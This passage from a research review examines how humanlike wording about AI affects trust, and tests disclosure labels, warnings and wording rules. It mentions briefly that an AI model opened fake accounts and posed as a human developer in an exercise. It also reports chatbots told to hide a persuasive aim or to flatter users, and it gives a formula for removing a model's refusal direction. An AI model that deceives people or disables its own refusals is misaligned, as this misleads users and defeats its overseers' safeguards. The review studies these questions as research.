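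Pooled estimates may also be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies that find an effect. The studies of human-likeness in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* averaged 197 participants. A study of that size with two equal groups needs an observed d of at least 0.28 to reach statistical significance.

If the true effect were 0.1, only about one such study in ten would get a significant positive result, and the average effect in those studies would be about 0.35. If journals published only those studies, a meta-analysis would overstate the effect more than threefold. Publication bias in this field can't be that extreme, since several teams have published null results. But a meta-analysis is more convincing if it includes a test of whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, which is a common sign of publication bias.

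### Weeks instead of minutes

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. People read about AI and talk to chatbots for years, and mental language might affect them gradually.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied repeated contact in a longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect of the activity on their relationships. The chatbot users felt a greater need for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

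With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It compared a chatbot with a game, not one kind of wording with another, and did not measure whether people relied on what the chatbot told them.

Within the chatbot group, people who saw Replika as more human-like reported that it had done more for their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day), but they did not score differently on an 18-item measure of social health. Some of the link may reflect how people fill in questionnaires, because people who saw more humanlike qualities in the word games also reported a larger effect on their social lives. In Guingrich and Graziano's statistical model, this relation was about as strong for the games (0.31) as for the chatbot (0.30). The link between seeing humanlike qualities and reporting a positive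 effect was much weaker for the games, so questionnaire habits probably don't explain all of it.

An effect can also appear late. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, people met a robot several times, and its behavior, positive or negative, affected their ratings only at the third meeting. The result was borderline, but an experiment with a single meeting would have missed it.

Whether small effects add up depends on how long they last. If each article shifts a reader's belief by e, and a share r of the total shift survives until the next article, the total approaches a ceiling:

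long-run effect = e ÷ (1 − r)

With a shift of 0.01 per article, the ceiling is 0.10 if 90% remains but only 0.02 if half does. Experience with a product may also reduce the effect, as seemed to happen with Chen and colleagues' companion video. To measure e and r for mental language, researchers would have to give two groups the same assistant for several months, with mental wording in only one version, and plant wrong answers along the way.

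### A small effect on a billion people

Hou and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter if it reaches a very large population or influences high-stakes decisions. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say over a billion people use conversational AI.

Suppose 20% of a billion users would accept a certain wrong answer, and mentalistic wording raises everyone's inclination to accept it by 0.06 standard deviations. If these inclinations follow a bell curve, the share who accept it rises to about 21.7%, or about 17 million more people. No experiment on wording so far could reliably have detected a shift of that size.

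But if mental wording instead lowered the inclination by 0.06, about as many people would avoid the mistake, and the experiments could not reliably have detected that either. Researchers don't yet know whether mental wording raises or lowers reliance, so multiplying a small effect by a billion does not yet make it important.

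## What rules for wording have been proposed, and have they been tested?

Proposed rules for wording range from avoiding the verb "know" to making chatbots repeat that they are not human, but researchers have tested few of them directly. The best-tested rule, a notice that the user is talking to an AI, did not detectably reduce a chatbot's influence, probably because users already knew. A notice quoting the chatbot's instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence.

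### Functional verbs

Inie, Zukerman and Bender (*First Monday*, February 2026) proposed replacements for eight categories of anthropomorphic wording. They want writers to describe what people do with a system, not what it thinks or does by itself. Glessmer (2026) lists some of their examples in the blog post *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*.

| Common wording | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
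| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Image recognition | Image labeling |
| The model shows bias | The model reflects bias |
| Chatbots are good at… | Chatbots are good for… |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| Prompt | Text input |

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained in 1976 that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the researcher could then convince anyone that it understood something. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, also supports the rule. Its lawyers Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, want writers to make clear that AI systems are "products—not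 people".

Inie and colleagues, including Zukerman and Bender, ran the closest test of these replacements in their earlier experiment with product pitches. Plain pitches did not lower trust overall. That result weakens one argument for the rule, but not the argument that better terms make a text's claims clearer and more realistic. To test that second argument, researchers could ask readers of each version what the system can and cannot do, and count the wrong answers. Experiments on descriptions have mostly measured trust and opinions.

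Bender and Inie admit that the new wording may feel awkward at first. It can also lose information. "ChatGPT assisted students" implies that the students got some help, while "the students used ChatGPT" does not. Making people the subject can produce a false sentence. AISI ran the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 opened fake accounts, but "AISI used Mythos 5 to open fake accounts" would wrongly suggest that AISI's staff wanted the accounts. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for such systems, to acknowledge that they act with some independence without implying that they bear responsibility.

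Some proposed replacements sound almost as human as the words they replace. Freire and colleagues suggest that manual writers could say an assistant "analyzes" a question instead of "understands" it, but people analyse things too. They also warn against relying on a change of verb, because "was trained" leaves out who chose the data and the goal, just as "learned" does. They advise authors to state both.

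Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, doubts that avoiding human terms for AI is worth the effort, since people may use them as loosely as they do for pets, appliances and the weather. If he is right, rewording a news story would do little for its readers, though it could still make a technical paper more precise.

### "Hallucination"

Bender objects that "hallucination" suggests perception. The word also lumps together very different problems. Brookings lists missing source material, unclear prompts, manipulated training data and plausible text that nobody has verified. Ruiz and Glazer, cited by Freire and colleagues, ask teachers to tell students that "the output contained an error". Freire and colleagues think this wording may make students more critical of AI output, but they cite no test of it.

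In an abstract reprinted in the Language Log post *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni argue more broadly that terms such as "hallucination", "introspection" and "agent" carry both a narrow technical meaning and a wider human one. A company could therefore advertise a model's "introspection" to customers and fall back on the technical definition when a critic objects.

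"Error", however, is less specific than "hallucination". A wrong sum and a citation of a non-existent court case are both errors, but most people would call only the second a hallucination, and a lawyer needs a warning about that kind in particular. Bender and Inie also reject the obvious alternatives of saying that a chatbot "makes up" facts or makes "mistakes". A writer can avoid the problem in a single instance by stating that the answer cited a non-existent court case, but a neutral word for the whole class is harder to find.

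### Naming the people and companies

Brookings wants laws to use verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for software, and to reserve "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. For example, a statute or an agency's guidance would replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement of which contractor deploys the face-matching algorithm, which developer trained it, on what data, and what thresholds define a match.

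Brookings offers no test of this rule, and the experiments on agentive framing give little reason to expect it to change whom ordinary readers blame. But courts and inspectors also need to be able to tell from a law who must do what, and naming the responsible party helps with that regardless of whom readers blame. A more relevant test would be to give officials two versions of a contract and ask them who has to act when the face-matching fails.

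A writer who has to name someone may name the wrong person, because on the first day after an incident, nobody outside the company may know who set a threshold. The recommended verbs also don't suit every system. "Rank" describes software that scores loan applications, but not an agent that opens fake accounts, so incident reports need other verbs even if laws do not.

### Removing human-like phrases from a chatbot's output

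Other proposals change what systems write. Bender and Inie criticise chatbots' use of "I" and "me", which they consider part of a design that creates the illusion of a conversation partner. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had already recommended avoiding "I" in 1993. But in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the pronoun alone made no overall difference to trust. Banning it would also remove "I'm not sure", a phrase that reduced overreliance.

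*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects many edits from earlier research that are meant to make a system's output seem less human, including dropping "I", avoiding "think" and stating that the system has no body. Of 11 papers that proposed such edits, only five tested whether they had that effect, and only four gave concrete instructions for making them.

The researchers then asked 350 people to rewrite chatbot answers to make them less human-like. Two people judged each of 700 answers, and in about 80% of cases at least one found something human-like. The human-like expressions included "I", small talk and offers of help, and a taxonomy by DeVrio and colleagues, also from 2025, covers this variety.

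Some participants thought that even "Confidence: 100%" sounded human, because it suggested that the system could consider how likely it was to be right. Others thought that long answers covering many aspects of a question sounded human. Removing everything that anyone found human-like would therefore also remove useful expressions of uncertainty.

Developers can also train a model to sound less human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, first built a measure of human-like tone. It uses an older language model, GPT-2, to calculate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" compared with "It said":

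human-like tone = log(probability with "he" or "she" ÷ probability with "it")

If "Hello!" is four times as probable with a human speaker, its score is log 4, or about 1.4. A score below zero means the text is more typical of a thing than of a person, as computer code usually is. In more than 400,000 examples from records of people's preferences and chatbot use, people tended to prefer answers with lower scores. The researchers then trained a model to favour lower-scoring answers and report no loss in performance.

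This suggests that companies could make chatbots sound less human without much loss in appeal or performance. It does not show that people would then rely on them more wisely, because the researchers measured preferences and performance, not whether people adopted wrong answers. People may also have preferred the less human-like answers because they had fewer pleasantries such as "happy to help", which participants in a user study felt made answers longer and less informative.

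In *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), people rated the chatbots in 2,240 simulated conversations. Among 628 Americans, companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user or claiming emotions, lowered how much people liked the chatbot and trusted its competence. Disclaimers such as "As an AI chatbot" also lowered both. The participants only read the conversations, so users might react differently in their own.

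### Showing ten answers instead of one

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) changed the interface rather than the wording in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*. They showed people ten of GPT-4's answers to the same question at once, to make it obvious that the text came from a program with many possible outputs rather than a person with one opinion.

The study found no significant effect on trust or human-likeness. But it had only 19 participants, mostly graduate students, and each saw every version. A study like this can reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more (2.8 ÷ √19), so it doesn't settle whether this design is useful.

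The interviews show how the idea could fail. As the researchers had hoped, one participant concluded from the conflicting answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But another found the variety "very lifelike", and a third pointed out that a person asked the same thing ten times would also vary the answer.

Agreement between answers could also mislead people. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, they "wouldn't even check Google". But in one set of ten answers to a logic puzzle, most were wrong. They gave a woman called Keira an elder brother, although according to the puzzle she was the oldest in her family.

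### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to require disclosure rather than regulate verbs or pronouns. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). It requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is already obvious.

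Two American states go further for companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services that included a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

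Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the idea behind Article 50 in the week before it took effect. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue for it and hide that aim. One group saw no label, and another saw a card and a permanent banner with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Another group saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

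| What people saw | Average rise in support for the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The data rule out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and about 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. A label may matter more on social media, where readers cannot easily tell who wrote a post, or when an AI system poses as a human software developer, as Mythos 5 did.

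Quoting the instructions worked, but it also made people less accepting of the methods used by the campaign behind the chatbot and led them to support stronger penalties against it. A health agency with accurate advice might get the same reaction if it quoted its chatbot's instructions. This approach also depends on companies disclosing their real instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audits.

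General warnings about a chatbot's behaviour have had weaker effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any outcome. Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong, and one added that such validation had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

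The stronger warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot (d between 0.11 and 0.18). Neither warning clearly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings affect people's opinion of the AI but not its influence on them.

The claim about influence is less certain than the one about opinions. The researchers had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were in the right, the 95% intervals for the stronger warnings included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, which are as large as the effects on trust. Influence may therefore have fallen about as much as trust did.

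Seeing the chatbot's instructions may have helped people more than these warnings did because the instructions were specific, so they knew which position the chatbot would argue for and could discount its arguments. People warned that a chatbot "may" agree too readily still have to work out whether it is doing so. It may also be easier to discount an argument about public policy than to admit having been wrong in a quarrel with a friend.

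Warnings can even reassure people. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that some participants took disclaimers about AI errors as a sign of honesty. One said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in its information.

### Could reminders harm lonely users?

In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeatedly reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could make some of them worse off. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that the two expect little benefit for users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation. People who turn to a chatbot because they are isolated might find it distressing to be reminded that it isn't a person.

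They also worry, according to the public radio station WUWM (2026), that reminding people a chatbot is artificial may make them more willing to tell it intimate things, even though what people tell a chatbot lacks the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer. This is plausible, even though the rule is meant to make people more cautious, because one reason not to confide in a person is fear of being judged.

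*Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful*, another UW-Milwaukee release, quotes Campos-Castillo on a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a desire to join the chatbot in its reality. The case suggests that reminding users a companion is not part of their world may not have the sobering effect lawmakers expect, but one case cannot show that a reminder would have caused or prevented such a death.

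The banner experiments measured a single conversation about politics or a personal dispute, so they do not test these fears, which concern people who depend on a companion for months. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which phrasing works best. They suggest that the harm depends on the subject, so a reminder could be harmless when someone is planning a holiday but cruel when she is talking about a bereavement.

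Freire and colleagues describe three alternatives from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, which also need testing. A company could explain the system before a user starts to rely on it, regularly ask users to adjust the chatbot's personality, or have the chatbot occasionally step out of character. Adjusting the personality might convey that someone designed it, without telling a lonely person at a bad moment that the companion is not real.

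### Training models not to claim feelings

A developer can also train a model not to say that it is conscious or has emotions. The leading companies differ on this. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them not to pretend to have feelings but to respond naturally to pleasantries. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could train Claude to confidently deny having moral status, but that the evidence does not support such confidence.

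Training a model to deny having feelings could prevent some false beliefs, but it would also make the denial useless as evidence, because the model would produce it whether or not it was true. Training a model to claim feelings would have the same drawback. Freire and colleagues cite the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's broader proposal that a system should prompt emotional responses that suit its actual capacities and moral standing. This aim is sensible but hard to follow while nobody knows what that standing is.

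Another possible cost is that a model trained not to attribute a mind to itself might become worse at understanding the minds of its users. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested this on three small open models from Meta and Google. They compared each model with a version in which they had disabled its refusals. To do so, they found the direction in the model's internal activity that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones, then removed it at every step:

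x′ = x − (r · x) r

Here x is the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state, and r is the direction, scaled to length 1. After the subtraction, the state has no component along r, and the model stops refusing.

The altered models attributed much more mind to themselves but did no better on tests of reasoning about what people believe, so suppressing such claims seems not to have damaged this ability. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports the same result. It also reports that earlier models did perform worse on such tests when their claims of consciousness were suppressed, but that newer ones did not.

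In the follow-up, the researchers also tested a third version of the models, to which they added a direction associated with claiming to be conscious. The table compares how much mind the models and 500 people attributed to different things, on average, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Mind attributed to | People | Original models | Refusals disabled | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
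| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |

The original models gave animals much less credit for having minds than people did, which could matter if someone asks a chatbot whether fish feel pain. But for chatbots, technology and natural things, the original models' ratings were close to people's, and both changes moved them much further away. One changed model rated technology at 6.82. The follow-up's title, which says that inducing claims of consciousness "restores" human beliefs, does not fit these results.

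It is also unclear whether training against claims of feeling caused the low ratings for animals. Disabling refusals removes much else besides that training, and it could make a model more likely to agree with any strange statement. Some results also changed between the papers. After the researchers disabled refusals, professed belief in God rose by about 2.9 points in the first paper and 0.2 in the second. Neither paper measured users, so the results can show side effects of the training but not whether it protects anyone.

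### Are mental terms accurate?

Supporters of these rules often argue that mental terms are false as well as harmful. Bender and Inie write that performing a task associated with intelligence, even flawlessly, does not make a system intelligent. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji call it technically inaccurate to say that AI systems learn, think or decide.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues (2025) examine two common arguments for this view. The first is that models' human-like behaviour is not robust. For example, a model may solve a riddle but fail when a detail changes, which suggests that it never understood the riddle. The second is that the behaviour has a cause that doesn't involve the mental state it seems to express. For example, a model may write "I'm sad" only because its training text contained many such sentences.

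Keeling, Shevlin and colleagues think both arguments are strong objections to crediting models with a full human-like mental life, but that neither shows that every mental attribution is wrong. A model can fail one riddle and still understand others, and explaining how it came to produce a sentence does not by itself settle what state it was in at the time.

They then explore two more modest positions. The practical position is that people may describe models in mental terms where this is useful and the benefits outweigh risks such as emotional dependence. The metaphysical position is that people may attribute states that require relatively little, such as knowledge and belief, while being more careful about consciousness. The second position would allow "the model knows the capital of Estonia" but not "the model enjoys geography".

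Mental terms can also be the shortest accurate way to predict behaviour. Suppose someone has moved a file and a coding agent has no record of the move. A reader who is told "the agent believes the file is in the old folder" can predict that it will look there, that it may report the file missing, and that telling it about the move will change both. A complete account of its computations might support the same predictions, but nobody could read it. "The agent's notes list the old folder" is better if the writer knows this is the cause, because an engineer can then also see what to correct.

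Whether a term is accurate and how it affects people are separate questions. For example, one participant in Inie and colleagues' study did not realise that a legal tool used neural networks because of the accurate term "weighted networks". The phrase "I'm not sure, but…" would have reduced overreliance even if the software had no state that could properly be called doubt. The notice that halved a chatbot's influence also told people about an aim. A writer could express that aim as "this chatbot will try to persuade you" or as "a campaign has instructed this chatbot to argue for its policy". Both sentences could be useful, whether or not software can literally try to do something.

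The practical position of Keeling and colleagues depends on benefits and risks, so experiments on users can help to determine whether it is right about a particular phrase. Those experiments cannot determine whether a model has beliefs.
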